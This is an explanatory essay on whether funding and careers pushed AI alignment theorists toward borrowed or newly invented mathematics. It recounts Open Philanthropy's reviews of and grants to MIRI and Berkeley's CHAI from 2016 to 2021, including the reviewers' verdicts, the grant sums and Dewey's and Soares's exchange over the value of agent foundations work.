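# How funding and careers shaped the choice between adapting and inventing formalisms in AI alignment theory

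## Adapted and invented formalisms, and who pays for theory

AI alignment is the attempt to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals that people intend. Much of the work is experimental, but some researchers use mathematics. They try to define what it means for a machine to have a goal, learn someone else's goal or reason well in limited time, and then to prove theorems about machines that fit the definition.

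A formalism is a set of mathematical definitions that lets theorists state a problem and prove results about it. Theorists adapt a formalism when they take one from an established discipline, such as economics or statistics, and extend it to an alignment problem. They invent one when they judge that existing mathematics cannot state the problem.

The choice between adapting and inventing a formalism is partly a scientific judgement, but it also affects careers. An adapted formalism comes with journals, conferences and professors competent to assess it, whereas an invented one begins with few readers beyond its inventors. Foundations, universities, companies and governments pay for theory on different terms, and some of those terms are easier to meet inside an established discipline. Money may have steered theorists towards borrowed mathematics, but theorists also seek out funders who already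 like their kind of work, and the two effects are hard to tell apart from the outside.

### Inferring goals and pricing conjectures

Inverse reinforcement learning is a clear case of adaptation, because it builds on the Markov decision process, which dates from around 1960. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, a reward function r(s, a) that gives a numerical score to each action in each state, and a discount factor β between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected sum of βᵗ·r(sₜ, aₜ) over all time steps t. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the inverse problem as inferring an agent's reward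 function from its policy or observed behaviour. The goal is to find a reward function that would make that behaviour optimal.

If a cyclist regularly takes the long road round a hill when riding over the top would be faster, the cyclist's reward function must give some weight to effort, safety or scenery. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a team that inferred rewards from behaviour in this way using Google Maps data. The team fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

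Behaviour alone never determines the reward. The cyclist may dislike hills or may like a bakery on the long road, and a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which introduced the method, calls this problem degeneracy and handles it by choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. Economists had independently met the same problem in their work on dynamic discrete choice, which estimates preferences from sequences of decisions, for instance to predict how car owners would respond to a new tax. Rawat and Rust (Rust helped create that literature) show that under a common assumption about random shocks to preferences, the two fields derive the same formula for the probability of each choice. An alignment theorist who adopts the method therefore gets algorithms,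 a well-understood limitation and at least two communities of possible readers.

Logical induction began with the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that one has not yet worked out, which standard probability theory cannot handle. Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of π might reasonably give a probability of about 10 per cent that it is a 7. But if a statement A implies a statement B, the laws of probability require that P(A) ≤ P(B). If the digit is a 7, then every statement implies that it is, including "1 + 1 = 2", so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. Bayes' theorem describes how to learn from observations, but it does not describe how beliefs should change when a reasoner thinks further about facts it already has.

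Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proposed a criterion for such a reasoner in *Logical Induction*. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an independent non-profit outside academia. Their definition treats probabilities as market prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner's probability on a given day is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. Meanwhile, a separate process slowly proves theorems. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can generate in polynomial time (roughly, efficiently) earns unlimited profit from those prices while risking a finite amount. If the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 50 cents however large n became, a trader who kept selling would win about nine times in ten, and the winnings would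 grow without bound. A logical inductor's prices must therefore settle near 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that this single criterion implies a range of other properties, including consistency in the limit and accurate beliefs about the reasoner's own beliefs. They also gave an algorithm that merges the traders into one and each day finds prices at which the merged trader would not trade. The algorithm is extremely slow, and most of the guarantees hold only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues called the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) later gave a shorter treatment.

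### Degrees of borrowing

Both routes mix adaptation with invention. The logical induction criterion weakens a requirement from a much older argument by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, that a rational person's beliefs should not let a bookmaker construct a set of bets the person is certain to lose. Garrabrant and colleagues also credited work on prediction markets and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s. Their own contribution was to limit the bookmaker to efficient strategies, let the bets range over every sentence of a formal language, and prove that a computable reasoner could meet the criterion.

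With influence diagrams, researchers adapted an existing formalism and then invented within it. An influence diagram is a graph with nodes for chance events, decisions and utilities, which are the quantities the decision-maker wants to maximise. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) traces the idea to Howard and Matheson (1984). In a causal influence diagram, the arrows must also represent cause and effect, so a researcher can identify from the graph what an agent has an incentive to do. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. In the example, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of education and so the grades, and gender affects neither the school nor the grades. The model's inputs are gender and high school.

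They then introduced a new concept, the response incentive. A variable has one if every optimal policy would change its decision under some intervention on that variable. To test for it, the analyst deletes any input that carries no useful information about the utility and looks for a directed path from the variable to the decision. The gender input is deleted, but the path from race through high school to the prediction remains, so the model may have an incentive to respond to race. Withholding the high school from the model removes that incentive. The same paper contains what Everitt and colleagues present as the first correct proof that an older test for the value of information cannot be improved. Decision analysts had pursued that question for their own purposes, so a result like this gives them a reason to read the paper whether or not they care about alignment.

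Some work falls between influence diagrams and logical induction because it modifies an existing formalism to address a question that formalism was designed to avoid. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that dates from 2000, interacts with its environment from the outside, so nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) keeps AIXI's mathematical framework but has the agent predict its own actions by the same rules it uses to predict its observations, and examines what goes wrong.

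That paper's question belongs to agent foundations, the theory of what reasoning, deciding and having goals are for an agent that is part of the world it acts in. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that traditional models of rational action assume a clean separation between agent and environment. MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), gives the example of Solomonoff's theory, which describes a predictor that receives one bit at a time from an environment and considers every computable environment as a hypothesis. If the environment computes the predictor, only environments that contain the predictor are admissible, and nobody had defined that set. The agenda got its present title later. A July 2016 note in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) explains that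 the new name would distinguish it from a second agenda.

Soares and Fallenstein gave reasons for working this way that had nothing to do with pay. They compared their aim to Claude Shannon's account of chess as a search through a tree of moves. No computer could complete that search, but the account made sense of the practical programs that followed. They also limited themselves to "uncrowded" topics, and left out program verification, which they considered crucial, chiefly because an active community already studied it. With this rule they steered MIRI away from subjects where academic posts were plentiful, deliberately, by their own account.

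MIRI's researchers could still have been wrong in places to judge that existing mathematics fell short. A researcher whom MIRI had once supported, commenting on *The Field of AI Alignment*, a 2024 essay by the theorist John Wentworth, faulted the institute for "insufficient engagement with prior research". The criticism fits *Logical Induction* poorly, since that paper discusses its predecessors at length, from Bernoulli onwards. One comment is also weak evidence about a whole institute, but it is a reason to check in each case whether the mathematics was in fact missing.

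### What payers ask for

The largest private funder in this area is Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by the online publication Transformer, it has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups concerned with transformative AI. (The same foundation is Transformer's main funder.) A large foundation usually wants a reasoned case that the work will matter. Its staff may also weigh field-building value, which is how much a grant draws capable people into the field, apart from its results, and replaceability, which is how far the work would go ahead without this funder. These two considerations can favour different work. Adapted work does better on field-building because it can recruit from an existing discipline, while invented work often has no other backer and so is less likely to go ahead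 without the grant.

The donor-supported Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes small grants, many of them to individuals. Funds like it typically ask for a short plan and some reason to trust the applicant, and can support people with neither an institution nor a degree in the subject. The grants are also short, so recipients soon need to show results.

Universities pay less than AI companies and grant more freedom. Transformer puts the average computer science doctoral stipend at roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. In return, a university expects a thesis that examiners can assess and, from anyone who wants a permanent post, publications that a hiring committee recognises. AI companies offer high salaries and computing power, and they expect some say over what staff publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review process "definitely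 shapes what projects people are even willing to take on". This is direct testimony that an employer's terms changed the choice of work, but it comes from one anonymous person and concerns findings that might embarrass the company, not the choice between two kinds of mathematics.

A government agency normally publishes a call listing eligible topics, has experts rank the proposals, and requires the winners to account for the money. Transformer reports that American federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment research, which is one reason non-profits depend so heavily on private donors.

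These terms can affect a theorist's choice of formalism in three ways, most visibly through the selection of proposals. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Viktoriya Krakovna (2017), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, credited the non-profit's grant programme with drawing researchers of different backgrounds into the field. She gave no figures and was assessing her own organisation's programme.

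What counts towards a degree or a post also shapes the choice of formalism, especially for people who need the credential. According to Transformer's summary of his account, the AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they avoided machine-learning venues. They said that they already worked with the people they wanted to reach, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. A hiring committee's preferences have little influence on someone in that position. They matter more inside universities, though demand from students and funders can matter there as well. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe cited such demand to explain the appeal of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal workings: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

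The last channel is entry into the field, which depends on whom training programmes admit and what their mentors teach. Applications to MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and the publication Transformer compares its admission rate to Harvard's. With that many applicants, mentors who prefer one style of theory could shape a cohort before any of its members applied for a grant. Choosing familiar people can have a similar effect. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who vetted applicants for a small theory group, told Transformer that choosing people he already knew was much easier.

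### Influence or self-selection

A payer influences a theorist when its terms change what that person works on. Self-selection occurs when people whose tastes are already settled go where those tastes are welcome. Money can still matter under self-selection. A grant that lets a committed theorist continue instead of taking an unrelated job increases the amount of that kind of theory without changing what the theorist works on.

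Krakovna's tentative impression was that safety researchers in industry assumed more similarity between present and future AI systems than researchers at MIRI did. This pattern fits both accounts. Companies may have taught their staff to assume this similarity because research on present systems is useful to them, or people who already assumed it may have joined companies while those who did not went to MIRI. There are signs that at least some sorting of this kind takes place. *We are confused about agency*, an essay by someone deeply engaged in agent foundations, treats its title phrase as a signal of membership in the research culture that formed around MIRI. Newcomers who find the phrase congenial can therefore tell where to apply.

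In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth describes how funding can reshape a field without changing anyone's mind. He imagines two newcomers on short grants. Alice takes up a hard problem, realizes after a few months that she has made no progress, and leaves for policy work. Bob takes up an easier problem, produces something tangible, and keeps both his motivation and his funding. Repeated across many people, this process fills the field with researchers like Bob. Wentworth also offers a psychological explanation, in which researchers glimpse the hard problem, see no way to approach it, and switch to something easier, so they change topics before any funder has judged them.

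Alice and Bob are made up. One reviewer on the forum where the essay appeared thought it mostly expressed Wentworth's preference for physics-style theory over the field's average taste, and argued that much of what he condemned was sensible attention to tractable problems. Wentworth's own example of a theory conference also complicates the story, because he says many of the people there were making progress and were not being weeded out.

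Dates are an obvious source of better evidence. If a theorist published in one formalism for years, took a grant or a post with different requirements, and then changed formalism, it becomes more likely that the funding or job influenced the choice. If the earlier and later papers use the same definitions, self-selection becomes more likely. Definitions and theorems are a better guide than titles and introductions, since an applicant can describe unchanged work in a funder's vocabulary. Timing can mislead when people anticipate what a funder or employer wants and switch before applying, so it helps to have the reasons they wrote down at the time, especially reasons that didn't help their application. Cases where someone turns down better pay to keep a line of work, or returns to an old one as soon as the money ends, are also informative.

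The strongest comparison would be with similar people who did not get the money. Rejected applicants are an imperfect control group, because funders reject them for reasons that may also predict what they do next. Krakovna suggested that funders might hold a lottery among proposals that had passed a quality filter, to keep the field diverse. A lottery would also deal with this problem, because winners and losers would differ only by chance. A funder could then check a few years later which formalisms each group was using.

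## Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI and to Stuart Russell's centre, 2016 and 2017

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy backed both kinds of theory. It gave MIRI $500,000 for the coming year, when most of MIRI's research consisted of invented formalisms. It also gave the University of California, Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) under Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science who had helped introduce inverse reinforcement learning. Alongside the MIRI grant, the foundation published a long account of its doubts and most of the expert reviews behind them, so outsiders can compare its opinion of the mathematics with the amount it gave.

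### The review of MIRI's papers

Open Philanthropy's staff found MIRI hard to assess, because its problems often belonged to no academic subfield and few people were clearly qualified to judge the work. They therefore asked MIRI for five noteworthy papers or results from the previous 18 months. All five were in highly reliable agent design (HRAD), MIRI's name for its work towards a complete, principled account of reasoning and decision-making. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff, because a larger grant would pay for more people like them. Favouring recent work also made it less likely that Paul Christiano, one of the judges, had collaborated on it.

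In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar studied a program that installs a new version of itself only after checking it. Gödel's theorems prevent a powerful logical system from proving its own consistency, so the program cannot simply rely on the proofs of a successor that uses the same logic. They worked in HOL, a logic used by existing proof-checking software, and assumed n nested "inaccessible cardinals", which are extremely large sets. Each generation of the program uses up one of these assumptions, so n assumptions allow a chain of n successors.

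Two other papers each addressed half of the problem that logical induction tackles. *Inductive Coherence* assigned mathematical claims probabilities consistent with logic, so that the probabilities of claims known to be mutually exclusive add up to no more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* assigned them probabilities consistent with observed patterns, such as the frequency of each digit in π. The fourth paper, Vanessa Kosoy's unpublished draft *Optimal Predictors*, proposed a Bayesian notion of an approximation algorithm. The fifth result was logical induction. MIRI had not yet written it up and asked for confidentiality, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the foundation's programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it.

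The technical advisors were Christiano (UC Berkeley), Jacob Steinhardt (Stanford), Christopher Olah (Google Brain) and Dario Amodei (OpenAI), who had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (MIRI, 2016). Two advisors read each of the four papers, and seven computer science professors and one graduate student provided outside reviews. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and its relevance to safer AI. The staff and advisors then met for a full day to compare impressions.

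Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to predict the reviews before any came in. Soares (2016), then MIRI's executive director, published his forecasts in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. The table lists them beside the verdicts, which come mostly from Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

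| Paper | Forecast for outside reviews (bad / meh / good) | Reviewers' verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% / 65% / 10% | An important milestone; about 20 people in the world could begin such a project immediately |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% / 60% / 20% | Neither outside reviewer was much impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% / 57% / 8% | One outside reviewer found faults in the proofs; the other thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in "a day or two" |
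| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |

Soares's predictions were broadly right, but two were wrong. He gave the first paper only a 10 per cent chance of a good outside review, and it got an admiring one. He also wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone called *Asymptotic Convergence* incorrect, typos aside. One outside reviewer found errors in the proof of a central lemma and judged that the results did not hold as written, but suspected that considerable effort could repair them. MIRI issued an errata note for the paper the same year.

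The best-received paper was also the one closest to an existing discipline, since Fallenstein and Kumar extended software that specialists in automated proof already used. It may have been received well because borrowed mathematics comes with readers who can appreciate it, or simply because it was better than the other papers. A single outside review is not enough to tell which.

MIRI had told the foundation that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress, because they lacked time for the discussion needed to understand the work. If so, lukewarm reviews are weak evidence either way. Dewey's doubts are harder to discount, because he spent 100 hours on the work and remained unconvinced. Soares later took some of the blame, saying he should have explained that MIRI mostly did not choose problems by asking which specific failure of an AI system each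 piece of theory would prevent. He had instead tried to answer that question when Dewey asked it.

### A dispute over borrowed mathematics

The argument over *Asymptotic Convergence* bears on whether MIRI needed new mathematics. In online learning, a predictor makes a guess at each step, sees the answer and adjusts. The usual aim is to do almost as well as the best of a set of rival prediction strategies, called "experts". MIRI's version allowed the delays before answers arrived to grow without limit, as they would if each question were a longer computation than the last. An outside reviewer showed in a few lines that the usual aim is impossible in this setting. If the answer to question n arrives after about eⁿ steps, only about log T answers have arrived by time T, too few for any learner to tell which expert to follow. The paper therefore assumed that one expert made the best possible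 prediction at every step, and gave an algorithm whose performance approaches that expert's.

The same reviewer listed research on delayed feedback, some of which the paper had overlooked or misdescribed, and thought the framework developed there would have worked perfectly well. The reviewer also asked why MIRI had not tried the simplest standard method, which gives more weight to experts that have done well so far. Soares had foreseen this complaint, predicting that reviewers would fault the paper for ignoring obvious simplifications. He explained that most of these would break the link between the online-learning problem and the one MIRI cared about. He also agreed that the paper was forcing its problem into a field where it did not fit.

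The reviewer and Soares could both be right. A specialist in online learning had little reason to value a strange convergence guarantee for its own sake, and the paper did not explain why it was needed. But Soares's defence applies only to the simplifications that would have broken the link. The reviewer's complaint that the paper restated existing definitions in unclear notation still stands.

Soares also had a more general reason, similar to the agenda's preference for uncrowded topics. He hoped that some deep problems were hard only because the established methods of computer science didn't suit them, and that they would be easy once someone approached them from an unusual direction. He added that such problems were often "an awkward fit for academia", which was part of the case for giving them to a non-profit. On this account, MIRI had accepted in advance that professors might receive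 its work poorly.

One of the foundation's advisors, reviewing *Inductive Coherence*, objected that a guarantee about what a system will eventually believe reveals little about a system that thinks for a fixed time and then acts. As an example of better research, the advisor described double Q-learning. It corrects Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that systematically overestimates the value of situations, and it improved the performance of modern systems. Another advisor felt uneasy about MIRI's approach and preferred to assume that a system's model of the world would be wrong somewhere, then make the system robust to the error. This advisor still thought it worthwhile for someone to explore MIRI's general approach.

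### Half a million dollars

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on its agent foundations agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from advanced AI compared with other research the foundation might fund. It held the second conclusion tentatively, since some advisors thought that versions of the research could be valuable if MIRI pursued them effectively. The staff compared MIRI's reviewed output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought that a supervised student would have been substantially more productive.

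These conclusions led the foundation to grant MIRI $500,000, less than the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered. The larger grant would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more full-time researchers. The foundation believed that one could make a case for any figure between zero and $1.5 million a year, and chose the sum that most accurately signalled its attitude. The $500,000 covered about a quarter of MIRI's annual spending, which was then roughly $2 million.

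Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI anything had little to do with MIRI's theorems. Staff thought their assessment might be wrong, and that if it was, MIRI was less likely than most to find the money elsewhere. They wanted more people working on AI risk and a wider variety of approaches, and they wished to recognise MIRI's early part in explaining the alignment problem. They also felt that MIRI deserved something for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

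The renewal terms of the 2016 grant gave MIRI an incentive to change subject, but the order of events does not support the idea that they pushed MIRI towards borrowed mathematics. Open Philanthropy saw a strong chance of renewing the grant after a year, but after two years it would probably want a stronger and more easily evaluated case for agent foundations, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine-learning agenda, or some other new benefit. It said it might come to rate the machine-learning work more highly, though it doubted that MIRI had any comparative advantage in it. MIRI had announced that agenda in May 2016, before the grant. After the grant, MIRI finished the logical induction paper, its most ambitious invented formalism, and that paper brought in the next grant.

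### The case for an academic centre

Open Philanthropy reasoned differently about CHAI. It expected a well-funded centre at a major university to make AI safety easier to learn about and to establish it as part of machine learning and AI. Its research into how philanthropists build fields suggested that successful efforts very often included new academic centres. Its staff also knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused than Russell on the risks that concerned them, and they thought he communicated well and had a good reputation.

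The research topics on the centre's provisional list started from adapted mathematics. They included inverse reinforcement learning from text and video, goals that depend on partly defined terms such as "health", and how human inconsistency affects attempts to infer what people value. The list also included conceptual questions, such as what an ideal value system would look like.

The foundation recorded a forecast with the grant, giving a 50 per cent chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one relevant technical advisor would think it had a reasonably good reputation in the field. The forecast included no target for research results. In its account of the decision, the foundation described several conversations with Russell but no review of his papers comparable to the one MIRI went through. The new centre had no papers to review,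 and Russell's peers had been judging his work for decades. Even so, Russell's centre received more than twice as much per year as MIRI, whose formalism was less familiar, after a much lighter examination of the mathematics.

Open Philanthropy's grant to Stuart Russell's centre almost certainly caused the centre to exist. Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the American military research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. Most of that was committed, or soon would be, and the foundation understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial further funding. He had applied for a National Science Foundation grant of $7 million to $10 million, but the foundation considered the competition too stiff to wait for the result. The money did not change Russell's formalism, since his work on inverse reinforcement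 learning went back to 2000. If it moved anyone from one kind of theory to another, it would have been the students and younger researchers the centre recruited.

### Dewey's estimate

In 2017 Dewey, who led the foundation's work on technical AI safety, explained why he still had reservations about HRAD. He said the view was his own and that staff, advisors and MIRI researchers who had read a draft disagreed with parts of it.

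As Dewey understood it, MIRI argued that advanced AI would have a huge impact and that people might be unable to intervene once a system became capable enough. It concluded that designers first needed a satisfying account of how a system should reason and decide, because without one they would make many mistakes, and even minor mistakes could be catastrophic. Dewey agreed that existing formalisms such as AIXI and Solomonoff's theory of induction were unsatisfying, that some design errors would be catastrophic, and that people should worry if nobody could describe what an advanced system was doing in a way that inspired confidence. But he doubted that HRAD would supply such a description.

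He put the chance that HRAD would apply to early advanced systems at roughly 25 per cent. HRAD aimed at what he called a complete axiomatic description, a set of axioms that fully characterises some aspect of reasoning. He had found no case of researchers using such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a working AI system, or to design a system that avoided one. AIXI was the nearest precedent. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that it inspired them, but he considered that a much weaker kind of usefulness than MIRI had in mind. One might in theory describe a neural network that predicts its inputs as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal predictor, but this might not help anyone understand how the network works or fails.

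Dewey then considered how few AI researchers supported HRAD. He would have expected a reasonable number of them to recognise it as good basic science if it were, even if its style was foreign to them. Given this and his doubts about applicability, he estimated a 20 per cent chance that a mature version of HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned systems if little other alignment research took place.

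Other research would also take place, however, and Dewey was about 75 per cent confident that one alternative was more promising. Researchers could train a system to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval, and to check with people when it was unsure, instead of specifying good reasoning in advance. Following Christiano, he argued that such a system would need only a rough grasp of human values, enough to know that people do not want to be harmed or manipulated, and that people could correct the rest. If this worked, HRAD would have little to add, so he lowered his estimate to around 10 per cent.

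Dewey used judgement as well as arithmetic in the last step. He did not multiply the 20 per cent by the remaining 25 per cent, which would have given 5 per cent. He had reason to avoid a very low figure because he respected MIRI's researchers, knew that they were far more optimistic than he was, and thought it would be wrong to give their view only a 1 per cent chance of being closer to the truth than his.

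He also described a case that counted against his argument. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, although few professional philosophers had taken it up. He attributed this to social dynamics and poor communication. The same factors might explain AI researchers' response to HRAD, but he thought this less likely. A few philosophers who had examined the decision theory closely rated it highly, and HRAD had no equivalent group. AI researchers at CHAI had also taken up other problems that MIRI had proposed, such as how to build a system that accepts correction, so they were evidently willing to listen to MIRI.

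Dewey expected most of the value of the foundation's current grants to come from field-building, and he thought HRAD was worse at this because so few AI researchers cared for it. In HRAD's favour, he thought other funders and researchers were more likely to neglect it. MIRI could also expand as soon as it had the money, whereas most technical safety work needed a good deal of the foundation's staff time as well. He concluded that the foundation should support some HRAD, but he thought MIRI was already about the right size and was ambivalent about funding more.

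Dewey counted the reception of HRAD among AI researchers twice, as evidence that the theory was less likely to be right and as a handicap in recruiting. This is legitimate because the two questions are separate, but it means that a funder who reasons like Dewey will strongly favour adapted formalisms even if the theory in each case is equally sound.

### Soares's reply

Soares called Dewey's account a decent summary of why MIRI gave priority to HRAD, but he rephrased the claim about minor mistakes. He meant that many choices that look small early in a design can make the finished system extremely hard to align, not that he expected every small flaw to cause disaster. He compared these choices to the decision in the early 1970s to have the C programming language mark the end of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which was still causing security holes decades later.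 He thought that if a careful team failed, it would most likely be because its system did not work, or because the team could see that the system was misaligned but could not fix it in a reasonable time.

He also thought AIXI was a poor test of whether basic theory is useful, because it combined ideas the field was already using. He preferred the examples of Shannon, Turing, Bayes and Judea Pearl, who developed the mathematics of causal models. Bayesian arguments help people design and understand machine learning methods, and he hoped a theory of reasoning about unproved mathematical facts would help in the same way. Any system that thinks realistically about the world has to deal with consequences of its knowledge that it has not had time to work out.

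Dewey asked for examples of failures that HRAD would address, and noted that the case Soares had just given did not start from any failure. MIRI then replied that broad categories of predictable failure, such as a system learning to mislead its programmers, shaped all its research choices. It said each piece of theory should help with many of these categories at once, so one could rarely match a particular problem to a particular failure.

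The exchange gives a funder little basis for judging progress in the short run, because a theory meant to improve understanding in general offers few intermediate results that an outsider could check before paying for more. Soares's examples were also famous successes, and a fair estimate of how often such work succeeds would have to include the foundational programmes that came to nothing. On the other hand, Dewey asked for applications to existing systems, which was a hard test for a theory that, by his own account, had its best chance if advanced AI turned out to look different from the machine learning of the day.

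### One reader and a larger grant

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI to $3.75 million over three years, sooner than it had expected to. It attributed the decision largely to two developments. First, a machine learning researcher, whom it did not name, had written a very positive review of logical induction. The researcher was interested in AI safety and had a reputation as outstanding, both in machine learning generally and with at least one of the foundation's close advisors. The staff had not previously found anyone with these qualifications who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. Second, the foundation had by then made several other AI safety grants, so a large grant to MIRI no longer looked like an outsized endorsement.

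The review did not win over the other advisors, and on balance their opinions still left the foundation sceptical of the value of MIRI's research. But the foundation now found it more credible that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable. A single strong review can reasonably support a claim that modest, since it requires only that an informed expert could see something in the work. The evidence is still thin, because a funder that keeps looking for an admirer will probably find one eventually, and nobody outside the foundation can tell how many people it consulted first.

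MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend from 2018 to 2020, and that MIRI had to raise the rest elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of an organisation's income, so that the recipient would not depend on it too heavily. The grant was for general support, unlike a government contract for a named project, so MIRI remained free to decide which mathematics to pursue.

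### The sums by year

The headline figures cover periods of different lengths, which makes CHAI look much better funded than it was in annual terms.

| Award | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, August 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 |
| CHAI, August 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 years | $1,111,110 |
| MIRI, October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1,250,000 |
| MIRI, February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1,326,250 |
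| MIRI, February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3,851,875 |
| CHAI, January 2021 | $11,955,246 | 5 years | $2,391,049 |

From late 2017 MIRI was receiving more per year than CHAI's founding grant provided, so it is hard to argue that the foundation deprived invented theory of money. The refusal in 2016 did leave MIRI with less funding. At $1.5 million a year it would have received $3 million over two years, but its actual grants came to about $1.75 million over a similar period. Most of the shortfall fell in the first year, when it may have delayed hiring. Soares also worried that other donors might hold back, either because they expected the foundation to cover MIRI's needs or because they took the foundation's caution as a signal to give less. He did not know whether this was happening.

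Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) describes the 2019 award as a supplement to the 2017 grant. The foundation's view of the basic pros and cons had not changed, but a committee for effective altruism support now set the amount by combining its members' judgements. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most beneficial uses of money and time, and the foundation regarded MIRI as part of that community. Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation in 2020, when it nearly tripled the annual sum. This was its largest increase in support for MIRI, and it announced no change in its opinion of MIRI's research.

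MIRI (2020) calculated that the new grant and the rest of the 2019 one would bring in $4.38 million a year, about 60 per cent of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021 and more than the half that the foundation had earlier treated as its usual limit. Good Ventures, the foundation's main source of funds, provided $6,243,750 of the new money (Good Ventures, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2020). The remaining $1.46 million was to come from a planned partnership with the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo, but other donors provided it after the foundation dropped the partnership. The foundation's share of MIRI's budget had grown from about a quarter in 2016 to more than half by 2020, which gave it more potential influence over MIRI's choice of work.

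CHAI's grant was renewed in January 2021. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley* (2021) gives the purpose as expanding research and student training. Open Philanthropy names Nick Beckstead as the investigator. He had also led the 2016 investigation of MIRI, so a difference between investigators does not explain why the two organisations were treated differently.

CHAI also benefited from Open Philanthropy's grants to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a non-profit that supports university researchers. These included $705,000 over two years, partly for machine learning researchers, and $1,126,160, mainly for a computing cluster. Open Philanthropy first announced $500,000 for interns at CHAI and later raised this to $1,050,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which compiles grant data. MIRI received $150,000 from Open Philanthropy to help programmers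 and other technical people retrain for work on AI risk.

The general grants to MIRI in the table add up to $14.6 million over about five and a half years, or about $2.7 million a year. The two direct grants to CHAI add up to $17.5 million over a little more than nine years, or less than $2 million a year. Including the BERI grants listed here narrows the gap but does not close it. These totals are only a rough guide to spending on the two kinds of formalism, because MIRI also used its money to run workshops, internships and a summer programme, and CHAI's researchers and students did much besides extending inverse reinforcement learning.

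### The twenty-year judgement in 2026

In 2016 the advisors agreed most firmly that MIRI's agent foundations work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within the next 20 years. Transformative AI means, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The leading AI systems of late 2026 are all products of deep learning, so that scenario looks considerably more likely than it did in 2016, although it has not yet happened and the 20 years do not end until 2036.

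One advisor, reviewing the paper on HOL, had more specifically expected developers to build systems "trained to reason well but whose reliability is ultimately an empirical question". This describes today's language models well. Companies train them on human writing and human ratings, then test them at length, and do not rely on logical induction or similar theory to build them. Dewey was also right that learning from human examples and approval would suit mainstream AI research. Much of his 25 per cent rested on the possibility that advanced AI would not resemble the machine learning of 2017, so by his own reasoning the figure would now be lower, unless someone has since applied HRAD to a working system.

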